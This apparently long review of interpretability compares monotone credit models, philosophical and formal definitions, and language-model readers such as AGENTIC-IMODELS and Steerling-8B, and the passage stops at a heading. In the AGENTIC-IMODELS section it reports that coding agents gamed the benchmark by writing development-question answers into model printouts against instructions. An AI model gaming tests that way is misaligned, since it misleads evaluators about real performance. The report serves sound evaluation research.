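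*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, December 2025) measured how much accuracy boosted trees lose under monotonicity constraints. It compared trees trained with and without the constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software packages and keeping everything else the same. The datasets ranged from 1,000 borrowers in Germany to more than a million Lending Club loans.

The loss in AUC ranged from almost zero to about 2.9%. On large datasets it was typically below 0.2%, often too small to distinguish from zero. The loss was largest, at 2% to 3%, on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many features. A loss of 2.9% would reduce an AUC of 0.800 to 0.777, and a loss of 0.2% would reduce it to 0.798. A large bank can therefore rule out predictions that its loan officers would find absurd with very little loss in AUC, but a small lender has to decide whether doing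 so is worth a larger loss.

Koklev's choice of constraints probably helped to limit the loss in predictive performance. Koklev based the direction of each constraint on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left features with mixed evidence unconstrained. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how much performance is lost by imposing expectations that the data already support. It provides less evidence about the loss when a lender insists on a belief that the data contradict.

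The measured loss of accuracy could also be too large. Suppose a bank has lent to people with a past default only when they had a wealthy guarantor. In its records, past defaults may look harmless, for the same reason that asthma looked harmless in the pneumonia data. A constraint that stops a past default from lowering the predicted risk would make the model less accurate on those records but safer for applicants without a guarantor.

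The benchmark shows how much performance models lose under the constraints. No loan officers took part, so it doesn't show whether lenders trust the constrained models more. The neurologists' ratings are some evidence that lenders would. The constrained trees would still be far from meeting the computational definition.

### When the experts are wrong

In all of these cases, expert opinion is the standard. But doctors and lenders can be mistaken, and if they reject every model that surprises them, they will never learn anything from a model. In the dementia study, Pazzani and colleagues conceded that trying to explain violations of their constraints might lead to new insights. A doctor who rejected the disease score because it subtracts points for age would be rejecting a perfect predictor.

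Agreement with expectations can mislead people just as badly. Kononenko's overview also describes experiments with Kirlian photography, which records the glow around a fingertip in a strong electric field. Some practitioners use a map, based on traditional Chinese medicine, that assigns sectors of this glow to organs, but no physiological evidence supports it. Kononenko's team recorded the fingertips of 105 people and trained decision trees to distinguish those who reported throat problems from those who reported no health problems. The trees misclassified 14.5% of people, and most of the trees first tested one of the two sectors, out of 75, that the map assigns to the throat.

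Kononenko took this as a sign that the map makes sense, noting that the chance of such a match for one tree is 2 in 75, or 2.7%. The other two important sectors belonged to the jaw and the kidney, and Kononenko counted both in the map's favour, the kidney because traditional Chinese medicine connects it with the throat. If so many organs can count as a match, a match is much weaker evidence than a 2.7% chance would imply. The trees may also have picked up some other difference between the groups, such as skin moisture, which affects the glow. A less readable model would not have led to this false confirmation, because nobody could have compared it with the map.

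The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't justify ignoring experts, because surprising patterns often come from faults in the data. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist who saw these features listed would rightly reject them immediately.

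Grote defends interpretable models in medicine partly because clinicians who don't know which predictors a model uses can't tell when to override it. But Grote thinks very simple models may not be feasible for many clinical purposes and sees more promise in neural networks with interpretable parts. Clinicians can also trust models too much. Faulty algorithmic advice has misled them in many studies, and junior doctors tend to defer to a model's output. When they defer, they don't supply the knowledge that the usefulness definition depends on.

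How experts respond to a surprising pattern matters more than whether it surprises them. The asthma pattern contained a real discovery, that early intensive care saves many pneumonia patients. If doctors had deleted the term as nonsense, they would have made the model safer but missed this discovery. They made it by asking how hospitals had treated the patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues likewise planned to investigate chest pain before editing its term.

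Pazzani and colleagues wanted to build some of this caution into the training. Their existing constraints barred the program from using any condition that contradicted them, however strong the evidence. They planned a softer version that would prefer conditions consistent with medical knowledge but accept a contradictory one if no other condition was informative enough. The neurologists would then see a surprising rule only if the data strongly supported it, and they could decide whether to look into it.

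## Are the two definitions rivals or answers to different questions?

The neurologists in the dementia study were unwilling to follow the rules, though they could easily have applied them. Perhaps they understood the rules but couldn't use them to understand the disease. If so, the computational definition and the usefulness definition answer different questions, and a model can meet one and fail the other. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have each tried to make this distinction precise, but they disagree about whether people can learn from a model they don't understand.

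### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. People understand a model if they grasp how its output depends on its inputs. They understand with it if they use it to learn about the system behind the data, such as a disease. Räz examines only the first kind and sets aside whether the model is right about the world. Räz's notion of functional interpretability also excludes how training produced the model. It concerns the model's behaviour across all inputs, whereas post-hoc methods usually explain one prediction at a time.

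Linear models are easy to understand in this sense for three reasons. Each coefficient is the amount the output changes when its feature increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. The features' contributions add up, so a reader can study one feature at a time. And, unlike in any other kind of model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who has seen how the disease score responds for one patient knows how it responds for all of them.

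Knowledge of a decision tree doesn't carry over from one patient to the next. In the invented tree for the same disease, age matters only for patients with readings above 140, which nobody could discover by studying a patient with a reading of 120. To understand a tree, people have to first see how it groups patients and then look up the output for each group. Räz concludes that linear models and trees belong to two different paradigms of interpretability, with no shared mathematical property that accounts for both. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that gives every patient a score of 12. Räz calls these maximally interpretable, but they are useless to a doctor, which shows how much the two kinds of understanding can differ.

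Räz uses the distinction to answer Lipton's argument against linear models. More inputs make any kind of model harder to grasp, so size is not an objection to linear models in particular. The sensitivity of coefficients to the choice of features is a real problem, but it concerns understanding with the model. In the flu example, the coefficient for vaccination was +4.4 in one model and −4 in another. Both formulas are clear, and their conflict matters only when someone wants to know what the vaccine does.

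The two definitions can be treated as answers to different questions, but this defends the interpretability of linear models by setting aside the question that doctors and lenders care about most. Most people who consult a disease score want to learn about the disease, not the score. The definitions become rivals when someone treats meeting one as proof of meeting the other. For example, a vendor might tell a hospital that doctors can judge a model because its formula fits on one line.

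*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* helps locate the mistake by separating evidence from interpretation. Evidence is objective information taken from a model, such as a coefficient, and interpretation is the meaning people give it. The framework's criteria for an interpretation are whether it is faithful to the model's workings and whether users find it convincing. Neither criterion covers whether the interpretation is true of patients.

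### Foreseeing a result without calculating it

A feeling of understanding is poor evidence that someone understands a model, so Räz looks for a test that other people can check. One candidate is a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks developed for scientific theories in 2005. As Räz describes it, a representation is intelligible to people to the extent that they can predict its qualitative consequences without calculating anything.

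The disease score does well by this criterion. A reader can quickly see that, of two patients with the same blood pressure, the older one gets the lower score, and that a rise in blood pressure never lowers the score at any age.

Simulatability, by contrast, requires the exact output but lets the reader work through every step to get it. De Regt and Dieks require the reader to foresee only the general pattern, but without going through those steps. A model can therefore meet either requirement without the other. A reader can simulate the network with 13 numbers but can foresee little of what it will do. A linear model with 1,000 features takes a reader hours to compute, yet anyone can foresee what happens when a single feature rises.

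But if two patients differ on all 1,000 features, some pushing the score up and others pushing it down, nobody can tell who scores higher without adding up the contributions. So it is easy to see how one change affects a large linear model's score, but hard to compare whole patients. This fits the apartment experiments, where people who saw eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's price, although they could easily have said whether an extra bathroom would raise it.

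De Regt and Dieks's criterion is probably closer than Lipton's to what researchers mean when they call linear models interpretable. Few intend to compute predictions by hand, but most want to see whether each feature raises or lowers the output. The criterion also makes intelligibility depend on the person and the period, because people can foresee more as their knowledge grows. A cardiologist who recognises 100 + 0.5 × age as the normal reading for a patient's age will see immediately that everyone with a normal reading scores zero, but a layperson with the same formula probably won't. Domain knowledge can therefore help people understand a model as well as learn more from it.

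### Do people have to understand a model to learn from it?

According to Räz, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that we already understand machine-learning models well enough to use them to understand the world. Claus Beisbart and Räz challenged this in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*.

The disease example partly supports both sides. Suppose researchers use the patients' records to train three neural networks that nobody can understand. One uses only age, one uses only blood pressure, and one uses both. In the population where blood pressure rises with age, the networks would explain roughly 0%, 50% and 100% of the variation in the disease signal, respectively. The researchers would learn that age carries no information about the disease on its own but a great deal in combination with blood pressure. This favours Sullivan, because they would have discovered something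 about patients without understanding any of the networks.

Suppose the records contain hardly anyone over 90, and a 95-year-old arrives. Doctors can see that the linear formula subtracts 47.5 points for age. They may doubt that normal blood pressure keeps rising at the same rate so late in life, and they can look for studies that settle the matter. They don't know what correction the third network applies at that age until they test it, and they may not think to. This favours Räz and Beisbart, because understanding the model helps people ask the right question about the world, especially where data are scarce.

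Understanding a model completely doesn't guarantee that we learn from it. In the suppressor variable example, the same formula fitted a population in which age and the disease were unrelated and one in which they were related. Understanding isn't always necessary for learning either, but it makes learning easier and mistakes easier to notice.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that we need the concept of interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the word has no clear meaning and that people can pursue the aims behind it directly. A hospital, for instance, wants few harmful errors, equal treatment of different groups and staff who catch the model's mistakes. It can compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't, measure error rates for each group, and plant faults to see how many the staff notice. If Krishnan is right, the hospital can do all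 this without settling the dispute between the two definitions.

Räz accepts that interpretability takes different forms but denies that this makes it ill-defined or not worth pursuing. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, yet they can usually tell whether a proof is acceptable. Similarly, we can state clearly what we grasp about a linear model and what we grasp about a tree, even though the two have little in common. Räz names four things that affect how easily people grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how non-linear the effect of each feature is, and how complicated the interactions between features are. These factors don't combine into a single grade. For example, a small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to follow, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

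Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that Räz discusses, shows how hard it would be to construct such a grade. MARS builds a model from lines that bend at chosen points and can multiply these pieces together to represent interactions, so it shares features with both linear models and trees. To keep the result simple, it penalises the number of terms and the number of bends. No theory determines how much each should count, so people choose whatever works well in practice.

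Krishnan's advice suits a buyer who already knows what to test for, but it is less helpful with faults that nobody has thought of. In the pneumonia records, zeros stood for normal heart rates. A test for this would have been simple, but no one had a reason to run one until they looked at the curve.

### Separate names in physics

Gambhir and colleagues keep both ideas. They use "interpretability" for understanding how a model works and "explainability" for connecting the model to knowledge of the subject. They look for models that fit each combination of the two properties.

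| | Explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Newton's law of gravity, simple linear models | Density profiles of dark matter halos |
| Not interpretable | None, in general | Proprietary language models |

Newton's law of gravity is interpretable because physicists can foresee much from its form. They can predict closed orbits without knowing the strength of gravity, and they know not to trust the formula when the distance between two bodies approaches zero. This is the kind of qualitative foresight de Regt and Dieks had in mind. The law is also explainable, because its parameter has a physical meaning.

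Halos are the vast clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies. To describe how a halo's density falls with distance from its centre, physicists fit simple curves with a few adjustable numbers to computer simulations. They know how each number changes the curve, but they can't explain why the density falls this way.

The halo curves also show that "explainable" doesn't mean quite the same as "useful". Gambhir and colleagues call them central ingredients in the study of the universe, so experts find them very useful even though nobody can derive them. Likewise, if doctors knew that the disease score predicted well but not why it subtracted points for age, the score would be interpretable but not explainable. It would become explainable once they learned how blood pressure changes with age, even though its formula stayed the same. Gambhir and colleagues accept this consequence because they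 think explainability always depends on other knowledge that people can compare with the model.

The best argument for giving the two definitions separate names is a look-up table. Suppose a hospital lists the blood pressure, age and diagnosis of every past patient and calls the list a model. Looking up a patient is even easier than computing the disease score, and the list is never wrong about anyone on it. But it gives no diagnosis for a new patient and contains no general pattern to learn from. Gambhir and colleagues call such a table maximally unexplainable, yet by the computational definition it is an excellent model, at least for the patients it covers.

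The empty cell is more controversial. Gambhir and colleagues claim that explainable models which aren't interpretable generally don't exist, because people must identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know. They discuss several apparent exceptions, including two that they count as partial interpretation. Some predictions in particle physics involve integrals that are almost impossible to carry out, but physicists can still identify where the result becomes infinite and how it depends on the strength of the force. A neural network trained to imitate a slow simulation is opaque inside, but people can feed it noisy or extreme inputs and check whether it responds as physics requires.

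If so, the claim is true but weak. Anyone who can run a model can probe it, so almost every accessible model is partly interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues first list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the models that are neither interpretable nor explainable. They then explain its predictions partly by a biological assumption in its design, that parts of a protein which lie close together tend to have linked histories of mutation. By their own rule, AlphaFold must be partly interpretable too, so the four cells are better understood as regions on a scale.

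If interpretability instead requires that a person can compute the output, it is not necessary for learning about the world from a model. A person needs some knowledge of how the model behaves, but can get it without working through the calculations. For example, someone who had never seen the formula for the disease score could learn from covariances that the score is unrelated to age on average, which many readers of the formula would not realise.

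Separate names also help people think about surprising results. Suppose a program searches for a formula that fits measurements of gravity and returns Newton's expression for the energy between two bodies, −GMm/r, plus an extra term α/r³. Gambhir and colleagues ask what an early physicist should conclude. The program's preference for simple formulas may be badly tuned, the model may be untrustworthy, or Newton's theory may be incomplete. The physicist can compute the formula in all three cases, so being able to compute it doesn't show which explanation is right. A doctor who sees an unexpected coefficient has to choose between the same kinds of explanation.

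### Interpretability as agreement

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a single definition that includes the user. Under it, a model is interpretable to a person if both reach the same result from the same input, once someone has translated between the model's terms and the person's.

Their example is a model that looks at pictures of the digits 0 and 1. It describes each picture by two numbers and outputs a third.

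| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we translate x₁ as "the digit is a one", x₂ as "the digit is red" and the output as "the number is even", with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. We can get an answer for the black 0 in two ways. We can run the model on (0, 0), which gives 1, and translate this as "even". Or we can first translate (0, 0) as "not a one and not red" and let a person reason that the digit must be zero, which is even. Both ways give the same answer. If they do so for every possible picture, the model is fully interpretable to that person.

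The translation has to be sound, meaning that the translated words apply to the same objects as the original terms. If we translated both values of x₁ as "the digit is a one", the person would call every picture odd, and the routes would disagree on both zeros. A translation into Latin could be as sound as one into English.

The table leaves out a red 1. If the model outputs 1 for it, a person who knows arithmetic will disagree, and the model is only partly interpretable to them. Agreement on the first three pictures didn't rule this out. To be certain, we have to check every case, and the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no feature. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. (That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, despite the comparison in the paper, but still far too many to check.)

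Linear models avoid this problem if the person also reasons linearly. Suppose a doctor predicts the disease score by taking the patient's blood pressure and subtracting the normal blood pressure for the patient's age, which is 100 plus half the age. We can compare the doctor with the model on three patients.

| Blood pressure | Age | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 20 | 150 − 130 = 20 |
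| 150 | 80 | 10 | 150 − 140 = 10 |
| 130 | 60 | 0 | 130 − 130 = 0 |

Both rules are linear in age and blood pressure, so each is a flat surface over the possible combinations of the two. Two flat surfaces that meet at three points not in a line are the same surface, so the three checks prove that the doctor and the model agree on every patient. With 1,000 features, 1,001 well-chosen checks would be enough. Räz emphasised that a linear model behaves the same way everywhere, and being able to prove agreement this way is a practical benefit of that property.

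A person can predict a model's outputs correctly and still misunderstand its inputs. Suppose a lender's risk score is the number of late payments plus the number of past defaults, and a loan officer has swapped the two labels. Addition gives the same total in either order, so the officer will predict every score correctly. But the officer will tell an applicant with three late payments and no defaults that three defaults were the problem. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with Latin labels, where the word for "one" stands for zero, and conclude that people need some further check that both sides mean the same thing.

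They also accept that every function is interpretable in principle, because somebody could always find a suitable translation and a way of reasoning that matches it. The definition therefore excludes nothing unless we say who the user is and how that person reasons.

### Shared concepts and manageable reasoning

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a person's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)". They say an interpretable model must also discard information that is irrelevant to the task, use concepts with the same meaning as the user's, and belong to a class of models that the user can reason about.

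They illustrate the last condition with a student who reasons only linearly and a researcher who can also handle rules with a bend in them. In the model, two causes cancel each other out. A medical version would be two drugs that each raise the chance of recovery from 27% to 73% but have no effect when a patient takes both. The student expects effects to add up on the log-odds scale, and so predicts 95% for a patient on both drugs. No choice of coefficients would let the student match the model, because in a linear rule the log-odds for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the log-odds for the two single drugs. The researcher can match it with a rule that subtracts something when both drugs are present. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

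Both of them could work with a linear model. This may be the best formal reason for the old convention of calling linear models interpretable, since they belong to nearly every class of models that anyone would consider simple. But it assumes that people can and will reason with linear formulas, and the apartment experiments cast doubt on that.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) reduce the requirements to three premises for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. They turn each premise into a symmetry, a change that should leave something the same.

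The first premise is that the model and the user share their concepts. If a change makes an object larger to the user, the model's value for "size" must also go up. Labeling that value "size" doesn't guarantee this. The researchers made copies of a picture with more and more red in it and asked three vision models which of two copies was redder. The models were often wrong, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. Hospital data can have the same problem. In the pneumonia records, a pulse of 80 appeared as 0 and so ranked below a pulse of 35, although both were labeled as heart rate.

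The second premise is that the output depends only on the shared concepts. Two patients with the same blood pressure and age must get the same score, whatever else differs between them.

The third premise is that the user can manage the reasoning. For a user who thinks linearly, the test is whether the output at any point equals the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side. The 60-year-old with a reading of 150 scores 20. Readings of 140 and 160 would give 10 and 30, which average 20, so the disease score passes. The U-shaped risk from body mass index fails because it was zero at 25 but 100 at both 15 and 35. For smooth functions, this test is equivalent to requiring zero second derivatives.

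All three premises are necessary. A model could subtract half a point per year of age at one hospital and add half a point at another. It would pass the averaging test at each hospital, since the test holds everything except the shared concepts fixed. If the hospital isn't one of the concepts, only the second premise excludes this model. The averaging test also doesn't limit length. A linear model with 1,000 features passes, even though Barbiero and colleagues want to exclude rules that no human could process. A separate limit on the number of features is therefore needed, and experiments have to determine how long a formula people can manage.

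In their comparison of existing methods, linear models surprisingly get a cross for all three symmetries. The method assumes shared concepts but doesn't ensure that the inputs mean anything to the user. A linear model of an image's pixels, for example, is linear in quantities that nobody reasons about. The other two symmetries refer to concepts, so they fail with the first. But a cross means only that the method doesn't guarantee the property, and a particular linear model can still have it. The disease score meets all three premises for a doctor who knows what blood pressure and age are and can subtract. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that being linear is not enough, which Lipton had already reached by a different argument.

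### Is there a place for trust?

Neither the three premises nor the four earlier symmetries include trust. To see the effect of leaving it out, we can change the disease score and check whether each version meets the premises for the same doctor. The last column, which is not a premise, shows how well each version predicts the disease in the population where blood pressure rises with age.

| Version | Shared concepts | Output depends only on them | Manageable reasoning | Prediction |
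|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| Labels removed | No | No | No | Perfect |
| Opposite signs for age at two hospitals | Yes | No | Yes | Perfect at one hospital |
| Plus sign for age everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor |

The first and last versions are equally interpretable, but the last one explains at most 20% of the variation in the disease. A doctor could understand it completely and still be harmed by relying on it. Like the computational definition, then, the premises can count a model as interpretable even if relying on it is harmful, although they require much more than a correct sum.

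The papers are less clear about whose reasoning the model has to match. In the example with digits, the person works out from their own knowledge of numbers that zero is even, so agreement means that the model is right by that person's own judgment. This resembles the kind of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues described. In the later position paper, the person predicts the output from a mental picture of the model, so agreement means only that they know what the model will do.

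A doctor who has studied the version with the plus sign can predict its scores but, as a physician, would reject them, so it is uninterpretable to her on the first reading and interpretable on the second. The first reading brings the definition closer to usefulness, but it has the awkward result that she could never learn anything from an interpretable model, because her judgment differs from the model's output whenever the model is correct and she is mistaken. The second reading avoids this, but it makes interpretability unrelated to whether the model deserves trust.

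Barbiero and colleagues do rely on domain knowledge at one point. They write that a model isn't interpretable for a domain if it violates a structure the domain requires, and their example is medical risk scoring, where they consider monotonicity critical. This is close to Rudin's requirement that a model respect structural knowledge, and it goes wrong in the same way when the experts are mistaken.

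Gambhir and colleagues give trust a larger role but don't tie it to interpretability or explainability alone. Interpretability supports trust because people who can see a model's form know where it will fail, as when the researchers used the apartment formula to find homes it would overprice. Explainability supports trust because people can check whether the model relies on the features they would expect, given what they know. Justified trust therefore draws on both, and the usefulness definition is only partly a definition of what physicists call explainability.

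Barbiero and colleagues invite changes to the premises of their formal theory, comparing them to Euclid's postulates, which mathematicians can replace to get a different geometry. But adding trust as a fourth premise would conflict with their view that, once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is a formal property that researchers can establish without a user study. Only a study of the users can show whether their trust depends on the model's quality.

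## What happens when no person does the computing?

Lipton's case against large linear models depends on how slowly people calculate. A computer runs a linear model with 1,000 features in far less than a second, so almost any model passes the computational test if the user is a machine. Some researchers now apply a version of the test with a language model as the reader. Others have dropped the requirement that anyone compute the output, and call an eight-billion-parameter language model inherently interpretable.

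### A language model reads the formula

Analysts increasingly hand their work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to write code, fit statistical models and report conclusions. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that the usual interpretable models suit human readers better than agents, which may struggle with charts. They set out to design models for agents to read, so they needed a way to score readability.

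In one test of interpretability, a model is fitted to data and printed as text. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, is given only this text and a question about the fitted model's behaviour. The interpretability score is the share of questions it answers correctly, allowing for small numerical errors. This measures simulatability with a language model as the reader instead of a person.

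Their illustration uses ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients. The data follow the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. The fitted model prints as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One question is what the linear model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are zero. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. In the illustration, the language model passes three of four tests but fails the one that requires finding the value of x₀ that produces a prediction of 8.50. With the other features at zero, that value is (8.50 − 0.01) / 2.98 = 2.85. (The paper gives 2.18, but with these coefficients 2.18 produces a prediction of 6.51.) Singh and colleagues point out that the printout contains everything the reader needs. A decision tree would make finding the input easier, because it shows its possible outputs at the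 ends of its branches.

They wrote 200 such tests and split them at random into 43 for development and 157 held out for a final check. Some tests cover which features matter, what the model predicts, how the prediction responds to a change, and which input would reach a target. Others use data with curves and thresholds. One checks whether a person could compute the model in ten operations or fewer, a limit that a linear model with five features just meets. Here are some pass rates from the development set, combined over all the models in the study.

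| Task | Passed |
|---|---|
| Name the most important feature | 97% |
| Predict the output for one input | 90% |
| Say which way the output moves when a feature increases | 82% |
| Predict with eight features of mixed sign | 46% |
| Find the input that gives a target output | 25% |
| Predict with twelve features, all in use | 24% |

These results resemble human performance, since people also have more trouble with long sums and "what if" questions. The held-out tests fit this pattern less well. The pass rate was 29% for predictions on linear data with two to four features and 90% for those with seven to nine. Each figure comes from only three tests, so one awkward question can change it a lot.

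### Short printouts and hidden predictors

Singh and colleagues then had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrite a model to improve its score and its accuracy on 65 datasets. Nine runs produced 467 working models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones. In the table, an accuracy rank of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
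|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, an existing opaque model | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM (new) | 0.49 | 78% |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS, linear with at most eight features (new) | 0.58 | 73% |
| Ordinary linear regression | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |

Ordinary linear regression scored higher than any other existing model, so the old convention holds for this reader too. The best of the new models scored about ten points higher and also predicted better.

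But some of the new models don't print what they compute. Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to data in which x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and only 0.3 below it. It printed

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

When x₂ is −2 and the other features are zero, this equation gives −3.2, while the correct average is −0.6. HingeEBM's actual predictions account for the bend because a second additive model, which the printout omits, corrects the first. So the printed equation is a post-hoc explanation of the kind Rudin criticised. The top scorer, TeacherStudentRuleSpline, has a similar fault. It predicts batches of cases with boosted trees but prints a much shorter equation.

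A simulatability test can catch this only if it includes a question on which the equation and the model differ by more than the tolerance. A reader who trusts the equation will then predict the wrong output.

Some of the coding agents also gamed the tests by writing answers to the development questions into the printouts, despite instructions not to. The held-out tests revealed this, because the affected models did much worse on questions the agents hadn't seen.

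The score also depends on which language model reads the printout. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, the score fell from 53% to 15% for an existing boosted-tree model and to about zero for an existing additive model. Often GPT-5.4 rightly declined to answer because the printout lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o answered anyway and was sometimes right by chance. Singh and colleagues also repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader. Many of the resulting models were variants of linear regression, and the best passed 73% of the tests, only four points more than ordinary linear regression.

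### Did the agents analyse data better?

A high score would matter little if the models didn't help agents do better work. Singh and colleagues tested whether they do on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and rated the agents' from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

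| Agent | Standard tools | With ten of the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The gains range from 8% to 73%, and the weakest agent gained most. Recommending a package of models might by itself make an agent more careful, so the researchers tried the same prompt with two older packages. The older packages changed the two Copilot agents' ratings by less than 4%. In a dataset on mortgage lending, the printed coefficients revealed a small effect of gender, and one agent's rating rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

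This comes closer to testing usefulness than most studies of linear models do, because it measures the quality of the work and not just the reading. But the readers and the judge were all language models. An agent can mistake a coefficient for an effect as easily as a doctor can, and a judge might miss the mistake if the agent's wording resembles the experts'.

### Right answers that owe little to the explanation

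A language model may predict another model's output without using the explanation it is given of how that model works. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tested this with models that classify text, for example by identifying a person's occupation from a short biography. A language model had to predict the classifier's answers with and without an explanation.

The researchers balanced the cases so that the classifier was right in half of them. A reader who ignores the classifier and always gives the true answer therefore scores 50%. On several datasets, the language model scored above 70% given only a task description and the class names. Matching all of the classifier's correct answers would account for only 50 points, so the language model must also have given the same wrong answer in at least 40% of the cases the classifier got wrong. Presumably the same biographies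 were hard for both models to classify.

Explanations added little. One method described the classifier's dentist class with clearly unhelpful words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Yet the average score on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons was 71% with either method.

Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", prevents general knowledge from giving the answer, but it also rewards any explanation that reveals the name. The researchers built a deliberately empty explanation containing only the name of the class the classifier chose, and it beat every real method when the class names were hidden.

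Explanations helped somewhat with three of the four language models the researchers tried, so they don't conclude that language models ignore explanations. The benefit was clearest on a hard task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, because general knowledge fails in those cases.

Singh and colleagues' tests are less exposed to this problem because nobody has prior knowledge about x₀ and x₁. The problem would return if the features had real labels. For example, a language model might answer that the disease score rises with age because many diseases become more common with age, even though the formula subtracts half a point per year. A fair test would use both the original formula and the version with the plus sign, and count the language model as successful only if its answers change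 with the sign.

### Does the machine's score tell us about people?

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans, and they leave the question to future user studies. There are good reasons to doubt that a high score means people can interpret the model. Many of the people who priced apartments seem to have skipped the multiplication, but a language model won't skip it out of boredom. Newer language models are also better at arithmetic, so a linear model with 1,000 features could go from failing to passing without any change in the linear model or the people who use it.

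A low score can be more informative, depending on its cause. If a capable language model declines to answer because the printout lacks the information, a person with the same printout can't answer either. The method can therefore find bad explanations before researchers recruit any participants, but it can't certify good ones.

People might still benefit indirectly. A doctor who would never work through a formula could ask an assistant how age affects the score and get a correct answer in seconds. But she would then need grounds for trusting the assistant as well as the score.

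### A language model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, August 2026) moves much further from the idea of computing a model by hand. It presents Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and defines inherent interpretability so that such a model can have it.

Like other language models, Steerling-8B turns a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and uses this to score every word it might produce. Madsen and colleagues split the hidden state into three parts just before the scoring:

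hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, ranging from broad topics to tones of voice. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1. To score a word, the model multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds the result to the word's score. The last step of Steerling-8B is therefore a linear model whose features are concepts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is scoring the word "bank".

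| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Finance" (activation 0.8 × coefficient 2.5) | 2.0 |
| All other named concepts | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.6 |
| Score for "bank" | 4.0 |

Nobody could do the real sum by hand. At ten seconds a step, working through the named concepts alone would take more than a week for a single word, not counting the billions of operations that produce the activations. Madsen and colleagues accept this. They don't claim that people can understand the entire model, and they offer a guarantee only for specified questions about its outputs.

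Nativeness, one of the definition's five conditions, means that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. "Finance" qualifies because its contribution goes directly into the score. A separate classifier that detects the topic of finance in the hidden state would not qualify, since the language model might never use that information.

Agreement means the explanation predicts the effect of a change. If we switch "finance" off, the score for "bank" should fall from 4.0 to 2.0. The prediction is exact because the last step is linear.

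Validity requires that these changes be of kinds that occurred in the model's training. For example, to see how much one word of a prompt matters, we can blank it out and see how the output changes. Most language models never train on text with blanks, so their response may only show how they react to unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in hidden words, so its training included blanks.

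Interpretation requires a concept's label to accurately describe what its variable encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Switching it off would have exactly the predicted effect, but a reader relying on the label would not know that this also removed information about gender.

Coverage requires the explained variables to account for at least a stated share of the output, with the rest reported. The other conditions would mean little without it, because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, so the three parts add up to the hidden state even if the concepts contribute nothing. To prevent that, the developers randomly drop parts of the residual during training so that the model can't depend on it. In the invented example, the named concepts supply 2.5 of the 4.0 points. The definition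 doesn't set the threshold, so this may or may not be enough.

### What the results support

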